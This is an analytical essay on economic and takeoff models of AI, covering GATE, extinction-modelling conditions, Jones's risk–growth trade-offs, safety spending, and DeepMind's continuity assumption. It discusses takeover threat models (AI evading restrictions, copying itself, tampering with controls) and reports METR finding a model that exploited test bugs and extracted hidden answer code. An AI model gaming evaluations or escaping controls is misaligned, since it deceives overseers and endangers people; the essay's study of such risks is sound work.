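The planner in GATE maximises the welfare of a representative household, which depends only on average consumption, with later years discounted at 5 percent a year. The planner therefore values a future in which a few people own all the gains from AI as highly as one in which everyone shares them, if average consumption is the same. It also has perfect foresight, so it knows from the first year how much compute every task will require. The planner makes every decision in the model, because AI appears only as labour that the planner assigns to tasks, not as an agent with its own aims.

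An optional module removes some of this foresight. The user gives the planner several possible automation curves and a probability for each. The curves coincide up to some point, after which all but the true curve level off before AI can do all tasks. Epoch AI chose this setup to study the transition to full automation. For example, the planner might assign a 50 percent probability to AI never doing more than 30 percent of tasks, and later learn that it can do all of them. The planner therefore invests more cautiously to account for the possibility that AI will fall short, but it still cannot account for the possibility that AI will cause harm.

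A second module represents the benefits of research that spill over to people who did not pay for it. By default, the planner underestimates the return on AI research by a factor of eight. It makes one plan for the whole period and never corrects it. This imitates companies that spend too little because they cannot capture all the benefits of their discoveries. But AI research can also harm people who had no part in it, for instance if someone loses control of a weapon or a pathogen, or if AI destabilises politics. The module leaves out these harms, and including them could mean that companies spend too much.

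Besides data, labour markets and competition, the paper's limitations section covers technological progress outside AI, the measurement of effective compute, the simplified list of tasks and other bottlenecks. Most of these limitations concern whether GATE makes automation and growth too fast or too slow. The paper never mentions misalignment, misuse, war or the loss of human control.

The GATE paper suggests that users try a cap on large training runs to imitate regulation of advanced AI. In the basic model, the planner has already found the plan with the highest welfare, so a cap can only reduce welfare or leave it unchanged. A government that used GATE to assess a safety rule would therefore see any reduction in welfare from the rule, but not the harm it might prevent.

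### The case for investing 25 trillion dollars

The omission matters most when someone uses GATE to judge how much the world should invest in AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the optimal investment for 2025 in GATE was 25 trillion dollars, or 24 percent of world output. The largest commitments at the time, such as OpenAI's Stargate project, were around 500 billion dollars. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, say the figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about 50 trillion dollars a year, and AI would capture much of this under full automation. Adding the module for research benefits barely changed the result, but also adding uncertainty about automation lowered it to about 15 percent of world output.

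They take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, and add in a parenthesis that it should be weighed against the harms of AI development. Those harms could change the conclusion a great deal. The planner gives up consumption now for much more consumption after automation. If faster development makes people more likely to lose that future consumption, each dollar invested is worth less and the optimal investment is smaller. GATE cannot show how much smaller because it has no term for this loss.

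But harm from AI does not explain why actual investment is so far below 25 trillion dollars. Including that harm would lower the amount that is best for society, but companies have little reason to count harm that falls on other people. Potlogea and Ho say they do not know the main reason for the gap. They suggest several, including expected regulation, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and the possibility that investors can see a flaw in the model.

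The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks GATE's projections are far too slow. In *Comments from Ryan*, written after about three hours with the paper, he calls some of its assumptions about AI research "fatal" because they amount to ignoring superhuman performance. He doubts that it accounts for AI becoming better at research as developers train it with more compute, or for AI speeding up the construction of chip factories. The 95th-percentile scenario on Epoch AI's website was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He suspects that no choice of parameters would reproduce his view, but he is not certain, partly because he had trouble with the website.

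The equations support at least part of his complaint. GATE measures AI labour in equivalent human workers, so AI can be cheap and numerous, but the model has no separate measure of how much better than people it is. Research progress depends on how much money the planner spends, not on how capable the researchers are. Potlogea and Ho themselves write that GATE rules out a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself rapidly without much faster economic growth. In the model, software progress that fast would require the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000 percent a year. An AI's ability to outthink its overseers is central to most arguments about losing control, and GATE leaves out both that ability and its possible consequences.

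Epoch AI's guide to GATE answers such objections by describing the outputs as conditional forecasts, which depend on the model's assumptions and are not the organisation's own expectations. It also warns that the program may fail to find the best plan for some parameter values, and recommends checking whether a surprising result survives small changes to the settings. This is a reasonable defence of a model meant for exploring how automation and investment interact. But readers need to know a forecast's conditions to interpret it. The guide states the assumption that AI improves solely through computing power and better algorithms, but omits the assumption that nothing goes badly wrong, which matters at least as much for how people should use the results.

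Potlogea and Ho also defend GATE on the grounds that it is criticised from both directions. Sceptics complain that it ignores robotics and the slow spread of new technology, while some AI researchers find it too conservative. Both criticisms are about the speed of growth, and a model whose growth forecast falls halfway between them can still rest on the most optimistic possible assumption about harm.

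Potlogea and Ho's result that growth accelerates sharply under many settings deserves more credit. GATE includes forces that could have prevented this, such as bottlenecks between tasks, and growth still accelerated when Potlogea and Ho strengthened them. That none of these runs produced a catastrophe is not evidence of safety, because no setting could have produced one.

### What a model of extinction would need

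It would be easy to add a variable to GATE that sometimes sets consumption to zero. Explaining why AI might cause such a catastrophe is much harder, and in *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) suspect that it may be too hard for any model that people can analyse rigorously. They examine what a model must contain before anyone could use it to check an argument for the hypothesis that almost any goal given to an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it without limit. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

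They explain the method with a rocket example. Alice says her rocket will reach the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is aimed at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can get many details wrong and still help settle the disagreement. But if the Moon stands still in the model, it can't test Bob's argument, however accurate the rest is.

The argument about AI has four steps. First, people cannot perfectly specify what they value, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in physical terms. Second, a powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, humans depend on those surroundings, so extreme disruption kills them. Fourth, restrictions on the AI will fail because it can get around them. Kovarik and colleagues derive one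 condition from each step and add two general ones. Their list predates GATE but is easy to apply to it.

| What the model must contain | GATE |
|---|---|
| Things people value are built from smaller parts and are not basic variables | No: welfare is a formula applied to consumption |
| An AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | No: AI only performs tasks |
| Some outcome represents human extinction | No: population grows at a fixed rate |
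| An AI has at least one way around restrictions, such as using other agents, copying itself, tampering with its controls or doing something its designers did not foresee | No: only the planner makes decisions |
| The modeller chose the design mainly to be a reasonably accurate picture of the subject | Yes for automation, no for extinction |
| Experts can find near-optimal strategies for the AI and prove that they are near-optimal | No: the program optimises the planner's choices, numerically and without a proof |

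A model that fails the last condition can still be useful for experiments, but not for rigorous proofs. The real world meets every condition except this one. Some simplified forms of poker meet it, but they have no outcome that represents extinction. Each of the other conditions makes a model more complicated, and none of the examples that Kovarik and colleagues constructed to illustrate them is simple enough to solve. The alternative to modelling is to build powerful AI and observe it, which could cause the disaster that the research is meant to assess. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

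The conditions are persuasive. A reader can check in a minute whether a model has any outcome in which people die out, and a model without one cannot be evidence against extinction. The conclusion about science is more doubtful. Kovarik and colleagues present it as a possibility and do not prove that every model meeting the first five conditions must fail the sixth. They also acknowledge that researchers might split the problem into parts and study each with a manageable model. Two of the studies they cite already do this without a model of human extinction or a dangerous AI. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed mathematically how leaving some human preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic when the AI uses resources optimally. Gao and colleagues measured how far a real machine-learning system departs from what people want as it optimises an imperfect measure of it.

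The AI argument is harder to split up than the rocket example because its steps depend on each other more closely. Alice can measure the speeds of the rocket and the Moon separately and combine them with simple arithmetic. In the AI argument, the damage from a badly specified goal depends on which restrictions the AI can evade, and that depends on what else is in its surroundings. Someone would still have to judge how separate results fit together.

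Even a model that met all six conditions would not give the probability of extinction, because the hypothesis concerns goals pursued with unlimited power. Kovarik and colleagues leave open whether any real AI could have such power. The lack of a good model is also not evidence that extinction is more likely, since they would expect good models to be lacking even if the danger were imaginary.

Their conditions apply to models meant to test the reasons for expecting extinction. An economist who wants to know how much risk is worth accepting for faster growth can use a much simpler model, which takes the probability of catastrophe as an input and works out the consequences. Such a model cannot test whether that probability is right, but unlike GATE, it makes the planner account for a possible catastrophe.

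## How economists put AI catastrophe into a growth model

Most economic forecasts of AI, whether they predict slow or fast growth, do not include a probability of catastrophe. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American GDP over ten years. Potlogea and Ho contrast this estimate with "explosive growth" of more than 30 percent a year, which would multiply output about fourteenfold over the same period. The GATE model's default settings give 23 percent growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

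Both forecasts set the chance of catastrophe to zero, though they differ widely on growth. Acemoglu's zero fits his view of the technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) places his estimate on a branch of its scenario tree where AI never learns to do all human work and is therefore assumed never to threaten humanity's existence. GATE's zero lacks this justification because AI in that model can eventually do every task.

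### The stopping rule

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should keep running a technology that makes it richer but might kill everyone. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford who studies long-run growth. In his first model, each year of running the AI raises consumption per person at a rate $g$ and carries a hazard rate $\delta$ of human extinction. After $T$ years,

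$$c = c_0e^{gT}, \qquad S = e^{-\delta T}$$

where $c$ is consumption per person and $S$ is the probability of survival. As a simplification, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume $c$ every year from then on. A social planner chooses $T$ to maximise $S \times u(c)$, where $u(c)$ is the welfare, or utility, that a person gets from a year of life at that level of consumption. Death counts as zero.

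Running the AI slightly longer lowers the chance of survival in proportion to $\delta$ and raises utility in proportion to $g\,u'(c)c/u(c)$, where $u'(c)$ is the benefit of a little more consumption. The planner stops when the two are equal:

$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The quantity $v$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American estimates put the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about 10 million dollars, or 250,000 dollars for each remaining year. Consumption per person is around 40,000 dollars a year, so $v$ is about 6 today.

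If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction a year, the planner stops when $v$ reaches $g/\delta = 10$. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, and $v = 6 + \ln c$, with today's consumption set to 1. For $v$ to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow 55-fold ($\ln c = 4$), which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is $e^{-0.4}$, or 67 percent, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the hazard is 2 percent, $g/\delta$ falls to 5. Since $v$ is already 6, the planner never starts. Jones calls both hazard rates "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is.

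In the logarithmic case, the planner also accepts more total risk when the technology is safer, which is odd. Rearranging the rule gives a cumulative hazard of $\delta T = 1 - 6\delta/g$, which rises as the yearly hazard $\delta$ falls. At a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, AI runs for 140 years and the chance of extinction is 50 percent. As the yearly hazard approaches zero, the total chance approaches 63 percent. This is hard to take seriously as advice, and the fault lies in the utility function, which has no upper limit as consumption grows.

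### Risk aversion and longer lives

Economists more often assume that each doubling of consumption is worth less than the one before. The coefficient of risk aversion, $\gamma$, sets how quickly the value falls. Logarithmic utility is the case $\gamma = 1$, and above 1 utility has a ceiling. With $\gamma = 2$ and a hazard of 1 percent, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 percent higher, and accepts a 4 percent risk of extinction. With $\gamma = 3$, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a 2 percent risk.

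The paper's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single gamble. If society adopts AI, everyone may die immediately, with a probability the planner knows. If society declines, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, as before. AI may also halve that mortality rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which the planner still adopts AI.

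| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption barely raises the acceptable risk, because people are already close to the ceiling on utility. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk to more than a quarter. Jones explains that lives saved are "in the same units" as lives risked, so they do not lose value as people get richer. Growth then hardly matters. With mortality halved and $\gamma = 2$, his formula gives an acceptable risk of 26 percent at ordinary growth of 2 percent and 29 percent at growth of 10 percent.

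For a planner with ordinary risk aversion, then, the case for a large gamble on AI depends on medical advances. The model assumes that AI is the only way to get those advances, since mortality stays at 1 percent forever if society declines the gamble. If slower and safer research would cure some of the same diseases a few decades later, the acceptable risk is lower.

Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a lower discount rate and $\gamma = 2$, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7 to 3 percent if mortality does not change, because more future welfare is at stake. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, partly because the birth rate is fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. A simpler example in the paper leaves out this effect and still justifies a risk of up to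 50 percent for a doubling of lifespans.

### What a year of life is worth

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious answer with a similar calculation. Their planner compares ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year with growth of 30 percent in a world where AI has taken over the main decisions. With risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028 percent.) The planner accepts certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. The acceptable immediate risk rises to 45 percent with logarithmic utility and falls to about 0.001 percent with risk aversion of 2.

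That last figure is thousands of times smaller than the 4.9 percent that Jones finds for the same risk aversion. The two papers use somewhat different growth and discount rates, but the gap comes mainly from how they value life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and they set utility at that minimum to zero. Their tables imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times the minimum. This looks like annual consumption in dollars, with the cost of survival left at one dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, that starting point makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption instead of 6. With a value of 6, their formula gives an acceptable risk of about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent.

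So the strict threshold comes largely from a choice of units, which nobody would notice from the headline figure. This choice makes the result more cautious, but it is as hard to spot as any optimistic assumption in GATE.

Their estimates of what society should pay to avoid the risk are more robust. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Valuing a year of life at 6 years of consumption only lowers this to about 80 percent. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30 percent growth the remaining consumption would grow back to the original level in about seven years. But the result depends on that growth occurring and on money being able to remove the risk.

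### Paying to lower the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) drops the second of these assumptions. It assumes that without safety spending, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. The paper values an average American's remaining life at 10 million dollars, or about 180 years of consumption, and gives no weight to people not yet born.

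On these numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The paper compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from broad ranges. The best amount of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. It is zero when the risk is very small or the spending achieves little, for example if the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if each dollar is only a fifth as effective. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research lowers the chance of extinction, so the ranges are guesses. Still, in this model, even someone who doesn't care about future generations must believe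 that the risk is very small or that the spending achieves little to defend spending almost nothing.

### A hazard that never changes

Unlike the one-time gambles above, the stopping rule has a yearly hazard, which stays the same for as long as AI runs. A constant hazard is attractive partly because it works exactly like a higher discount rate, as Growiec and Prettner point out for risks from causes other than AI, so an economist can add one to a standard growth model without making it harder to solve. It is also a natural choice when there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate how the hazard changes over time.

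But AI may become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. If the hazard in the logarithmic example starts at 1 percent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year, the planner stops after about 5 years instead of 40 and accepts an extinction risk of 6.5 percent instead of 33. Anyone who assumes today's hazard will stay constant will run AI for much too long if the hazard is rising.

If the danger falls over time, assuming a constant hazard is too pessimistic. With a constant hazard of 2 percent a year, a planner following the stopping rule would not use AI at all. But if that hazard lasted only ten years and then disappeared, the total risk would be 18 percent, and a planner with logarithmic utility would accept it in exchange for the unlimited growth that followed.

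In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes the hazard rise with capability. He takes from the AI Futures Project the judgements that takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of humans permanently losing control of AI. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month (as a rate, it can exceed 1), and three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. A company that stopped after 15 months would therefore have run a 29 percent risk. Under a constant hazard with the same total, that risk would be 69 percent, and stopping so late would look almost pointless.

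The timing follows from a curve that Gan chose, and the paper describes its numbers as implications of the AI Futures Project's judgements, not as estimates. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. The model also assumes, optimistically, that the danger ends when takeoff does, for example because an AI that is still under control helps to align its successors.

### Speed and safety effort

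Under the stopping rule, the only way to avoid risk is to stop, because neither slower development nor safety research makes a given level of AI safer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while researchers lower the risk, and says that calculations like his apply once the risk can't be lowered further. That is a fair defence of using the rule for the final decision, but anyone who applies it earlier will either accept risks that a delay could have removed or permanently give up a technology that only needed more work.

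The rule also treats stopping as perfectly safe, which makes stopping look better than it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that some dangerous technologies already exist, such as nuclear weapons. They call the danger of remaining at a given level of technology state risk. If the hazard at technology level $A$ is $\delta(A)$, and technology advances at speed $\dot A$, the cumulative risk is

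$$\int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Moving through a dangerous range of technology levels twice as fast halves the risk in that range. If technology eventually makes the world safe, faster progress improves the odds of reaching that point, and if it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. The argument for speed is stronger once wealth is included, because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety.

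Transition risk, by contrast, comes from the act of developing something new. If every experiment carries a fixed risk, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. The abstract of the later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), still concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero. According to a passage from that version quoted by the business blog 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), however, faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. That could easily be the case when AI companies cut testing time to release models sooner.

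The case for speed also depends on safety keeping pace with dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. They expect good policy to prevent this. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in a comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that an earlier version of the argument treats safety policy as one global decision that maximises welfare. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the risk instead depends on how competing firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off.

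Gan includes both kinds of danger and lets safety research reduce them. If a company pauses for 12 months at the start of takeoff and continues its usual safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent. The extra year adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard because early models are not very dangerous. The research cuts all later hazard by 64 percent.

However, the 40 percent is an input. It is the AI Futures Project's judgement about a regime in which outside assessors limit each company's risk, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that the model would reproduce it. If research is half as productive, the same equation gives 57 percent. If research achieves nothing, it gives 76 percent, slightly worse than no pause. A model that leaves out safety effort therefore underrates a pause if the research works, and a model that leaves out state risk overrates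 a pause if the research fails.

### Outcomes other than extinction

Economists have a practical reason to model extinction as the only AI disaster. Governments already put a price on the risk of death, but no comparable figure exists for living under an AI's control. In Jones's models, either everyone dies or everyone gets richer, and a 10 percent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people consider extinction worse, and modeling it that way would lower the acceptable risk.

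Under this accounting, disasters short of extinction matter more than their absence from the models suggests. Suppose AI had a 50 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity and no chance of killing everyone. The expected loss would be 5 percent of the population, enough to use up all the risk that a planner with $\gamma = 2$ accepts for growth of 10 percent. Leaving out such disasters favours going ahead. So does leaving out futures that people would consider worse than death, which a model would have to give a utility below zero.

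Growiec and Prettner use a broader definition of doom, which includes permanent disempowerment, where people survive but lose control of their future. Their calculations give disempowerment the same value as extinction, zero. That exaggerates the loss if people without power live comfortably, and understates it if they suffer. The paper considers only disasters that follow an AI takeover, not accidents or deliberate misuse by people, so the total risk from AI should be higher than the risk it analyses.

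## Smooth capability curves and the jumps they leave out

In Gan's model, the hazard rises with AI capability, so the results depend on how fast capability grows during takeoff. Forecasters get that speed from takeoff models, which use a curve to convert computing power and research effort into capability. The curves are smooth, so a small increase in input gives a small increase in capability. In ordinary use they never produce a discontinuity, which is a change in capability or harm much larger than expected from the preceding trend.

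Assuming that AI capabilities grow smoothly is optimistic because it implies that every large advance follows a series of smaller ones, so people who keep measuring should see it coming. Smooth growth can still be fast enough to take AI from useful to superhuman in months.

### From compute to automated tasks

Like GATE, Davidson's 2023 model turns spending on chips and research into effective compute. AI takes over each cognitive task once the largest training run meets that task's compute requirement, and the people who did it move to the remaining tasks. Some of the automated tasks are part of AI research, so progress speeds up. When AI can do 6 percent of cognitive work, investors recognize its potential and spending grows faster.

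Two numbers largely determine how long takeoff lasts. Davidson put the requirement for automating all cognitive work at $10^{36}$ operations, using the algorithms of 2020, and the requirement for automating 20 percent of it at 10,000 times less. He measures takeoff from the second milestone to the first. If effective compute grew by a constant factor $g$ each year, takeoff would last

$$\frac{\log G}{\log g}\ \text{years}$$

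where $G$ is the gap between the two requirements. Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year by then, and possibly a hundredfold. With his gap of 10,000, takeoff lasts 5.7 years at the slower rate and 2 years at the faster one. With a gap of 10, it lasts 17 months or 6 months.

Some of the inputs are measurements. Researchers had found that computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, and that the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled every 10 to 16 months. But the gap and the requirement for full automation are guesses, and some of Davidson's evidence suggests a small gap while some suggests a large one. The evidence for a small gap is that chimpanzees might be unable to do a fifth of human cognitive work even if evolution had shaped them for it, yet human brains have only about three times as many synapses, and a model three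 times larger needs about ten times the training compute. But AI can memorise vast amounts and never tires, so it might do a fifth of the work long before it could do the rest, which would mean a large gap.

The forecast depends heavily on these guesses. Davidson gave a 25 percent chance that takeoff would last less than a year, assuming a median requirement of $10^{36}$ operations. He would have given 40 percent if the median were $10^{31}$.

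Davidson forecast what AI could do, and he expected its effect on the world to follow a different path. If AI stays under control, businesses and governments will probably adopt it more slowly than it improves. If it does not, its impact could jump when AI systems with goals of their own first act together against people. He also gave a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than 3 trillion dollars a year to the world economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. In that case, economic statistics would give little warning. The model's main output, the share of tasks that AI could do, would rise smoothly through a takeover.

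### One parameter on both sides of 20 percent

The model's code derives the compute requirement for every share of tasks from the same gap, $G$. It divides the gap into seven equal multiplicative steps, each a factor of $G^{1/7}$. Automating half of all tasks takes four steps less compute than automating all of them, automating 20 percent takes seven steps less, and automating the first tasks takes ten and a half steps less. With Davidson's values, automation spreads over a millionfold range of compute. GATE's default curve is equally wide.

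A critic who read the code found that this construction oddly makes the requirements below 20 percent depend on the gap. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, but doesn't change their mind about the first 20 percent. They would set full automation to $10^{39}$ operations and the gap to $10^7$. The table shows what the original code does with these values and what it does after the critic removed that dependence. The entries follow from the formulas in each version.

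| Share of tasks automated | Davidson's values | Harder final tasks, original code | Harder final tasks, critic's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10^{36}$ | $10^{39}$ | $10^{39}$ |
| 50% | $10^{33.7}$ | $10^{35}$ | $10^{36.7}$ |
| 20% | $10^{32}$ | $10^{32}$ | $10^{32}$ |
| 10% | $10^{31.1}$ | $10^{30.5}$ | $10^{31.1}$ |
| 5% | $10^{30.6}$ | $10^{29.5}$ | $10^{30.6}$ |
| First tasks | $10^{30}$ | $10^{28.5}$ | $10^{30}$ |

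In the original code, raising the difficulty of the last tasks also lowers the difficulty of the first ones. The requirement for 5 percent automation falls about twelvefold, and investors wake up roughly two and a half years sooner. Believing that the last tasks are harder doesn't justify either change.

The critic's other example is closer to a discontinuity. Suppose that one clever algorithm would turn an AI that can do 20 percent of tasks into one that can do them all. The nearest setting is a gap of about 1. The original code then gives almost every task the same requirement, so no early automation alerts investors. Compared with Davidson's values, they wake up three years later, but full automation still arrives a little over a year sooner. In the critic's version, early automation is unchanged and full automation arrives 3.4 years sooner. A user can therefore make Davidson's whole curve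 almost vertical, but adding a jump at one point on an otherwise gradual curve requires new code.

The critic also objected to a general lesson Davidson drew from the model, that full automation of a given difficulty arrives earlier if takeoff is slower. This is true in the model because, if the last tasks are no harder but the gap between the first and last tasks is larger, AI can do the first tasks sooner and starts speeding up research sooner. But in the real world, whatever slows takeoff may change other things as well. If the harder tasks prove difficult to automate, AI may also be a poor substitute for human researchers, in which case takeoff is slower and full automation comes later. Changing one parameter at a time shows how the world would behave only if the quantities the parameters represent vary independently.

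### From time horizons to research taste

The AI Futures Project relies on a measured trend instead of comparisons with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post introducing its rebuilt model, describes three stages.

The first ends with an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. To estimate the effective compute such an AI requires, the forecasters extend METR's series of time horizons and guess what horizon it would need. They allow for slower growth in computing power and for AI that speeds up its own development. They also think each doubling of the horizon should eventually become easier than the last. They argue that AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, so the trend should "shoot to infinity".

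In the second stage, improving the AI's research taste matters most. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but it still has limited computing power to run them, so choosing good experiments becomes more valuable. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher. Its length depends on how much automated coding has sped up research, how good the AI's taste was at the start and how quickly that taste improves.

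In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence. The forecasters define superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional. They call their conversion from research skill to general ability very rough.

The pace of the third stage depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out a simpler equation for this kind of feedback. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the efficiency $A$ of AI software grows as

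$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

where $k$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures how much extra research effort adds to progress and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date. With a difference of 0.2, for example, each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight times the length of the first. If $\lambda$ is smaller than $\beta$, the doublings slow down and the explosion fizzles.

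The available measurements are consistent with either outcome. The best data come from computer chess, where the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields, including computer vision, the median estimate is above 1 but not statistically distinguishable from it. Shah and colleagues note that the equation overstates growth because it omits the computing power that experiments need, and understates it because it holds the number of chips fixed.

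The AI Futures Model starts from measurements, but its later stages rest mostly on judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, trusts it less for takeoff speed than for dates, because the automation of AI research is poorly understood. Even the measured part is becoming less certain. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. The model had exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

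In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best researcher to superintelligence in months, and in others it stalls until more chips arrive. But the same formulas apply in all three stages, and the milestones are points on a continuous path. No stage has a term for a discovery that suddenly makes existing chips far more useful.

### DeepMind's continuity assumption

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the company's plan for avoiding severe harm from AI. In their paper, they state the assumption that takeoff models build into their curves, and call it "approximate continuity". They assume that general capabilities will improve fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as computing power, data and research effort increase.

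Much of the plan depends on progress being continuous, which would let developers test their safety methods on each generation of AI and discover mistaken assumptions before the stakes rise. They would need to prepare only for abilities that could plausibly appear in the next few steps up in scale, not for arbitrarily powerful systems. For instance, they could improve misuse detection as AI gets better at hacking, and secure their computers before AI learns to copy itself out of them. If abilities arrived unpredictably, adequate protection would require too many resources.

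The plan allows for sudden improvements if they are rare, each is confined to a narrow skill, and none takes AI from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one jump. Shah and colleagues reason that an AI with one unexpected skill would usually still lack other skills it needed to do serious harm.

People who expect smooth progress first point to the history of technology. When many people work on a problem, they divide it into parts, and after a breakthrough in one part, the others still limit overall progress. A search for exceptions found several inventions that delivered more than a century of progress at once on some measure, but the researchers still thought a jump in AI fairly unlikely.

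The evidence from AI itself is strongest for averages over many tasks. One study that Shah and colleagues cite predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute that went into the model. Another study predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 points. An error that large would matter to a company whose safety measures depend on a particular score.

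Performance on single tasks improves less smoothly. On some tasks, larger models do no better than smaller ones over a wide range of compute and then improve abruptly. Shah and colleagues looked for cases where a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct, and found only a few. GPT-3 did this on a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 did it on a test designed to be hard for language models. In both cases, training compute had increased about tenfold or more, so tests of models in between might have shown a gradual rise.

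Strict scoring also makes progress look more abrupt. If a test accepts only a perfectly correct answer, a model that gets steadily better at each part of the answer scores near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. Partial credit removes most of these jumps. But Shah and colleagues observe that people usually care about the strict measure, and that researchers tend to find the smooth one only after a jump has surprised them.

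They think the best argument for future jumps is that some level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. They think this is unlikely to matter much, because other fields also have thresholds and abrupt progress is still rare there. A more practical worry is that someone outside the company that built a publicly available model could find a new way of using it that greatly improves it. Everyone could then gain abilities that no safety test had covered, with hardly any new compute.

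The assumption is that progress is smooth relative to inputs, not necessarily over time. If AI takes over AI research, ability could leap in a few weeks without violating the assumption, because the AI's own research effort counts as an input. Shah and colleagues accept that safety work would then have to speed up too, with AI doing much of it. That is a coherent plan for a laboratory, but a parliament or a regulator cannot speed up in the same way, so for them the leap would in practice be a discontinuity.

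Shah and colleagues state the continuity assumption openly and explain what depends on it, so a reader who doubts it knows which parts of the plan to doubt. A reader looking at a takeoff curve can't tell which of its results depend on continuity.

### Steady improvement and sudden success

Even if every underlying skill improves smoothly, an AI can suddenly start succeeding at a long task. Suppose the task has $n$ steps, the AI completes each with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success is then $p^n$.

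| Reliability per step | Success on a 100-step task | Length of task with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps |

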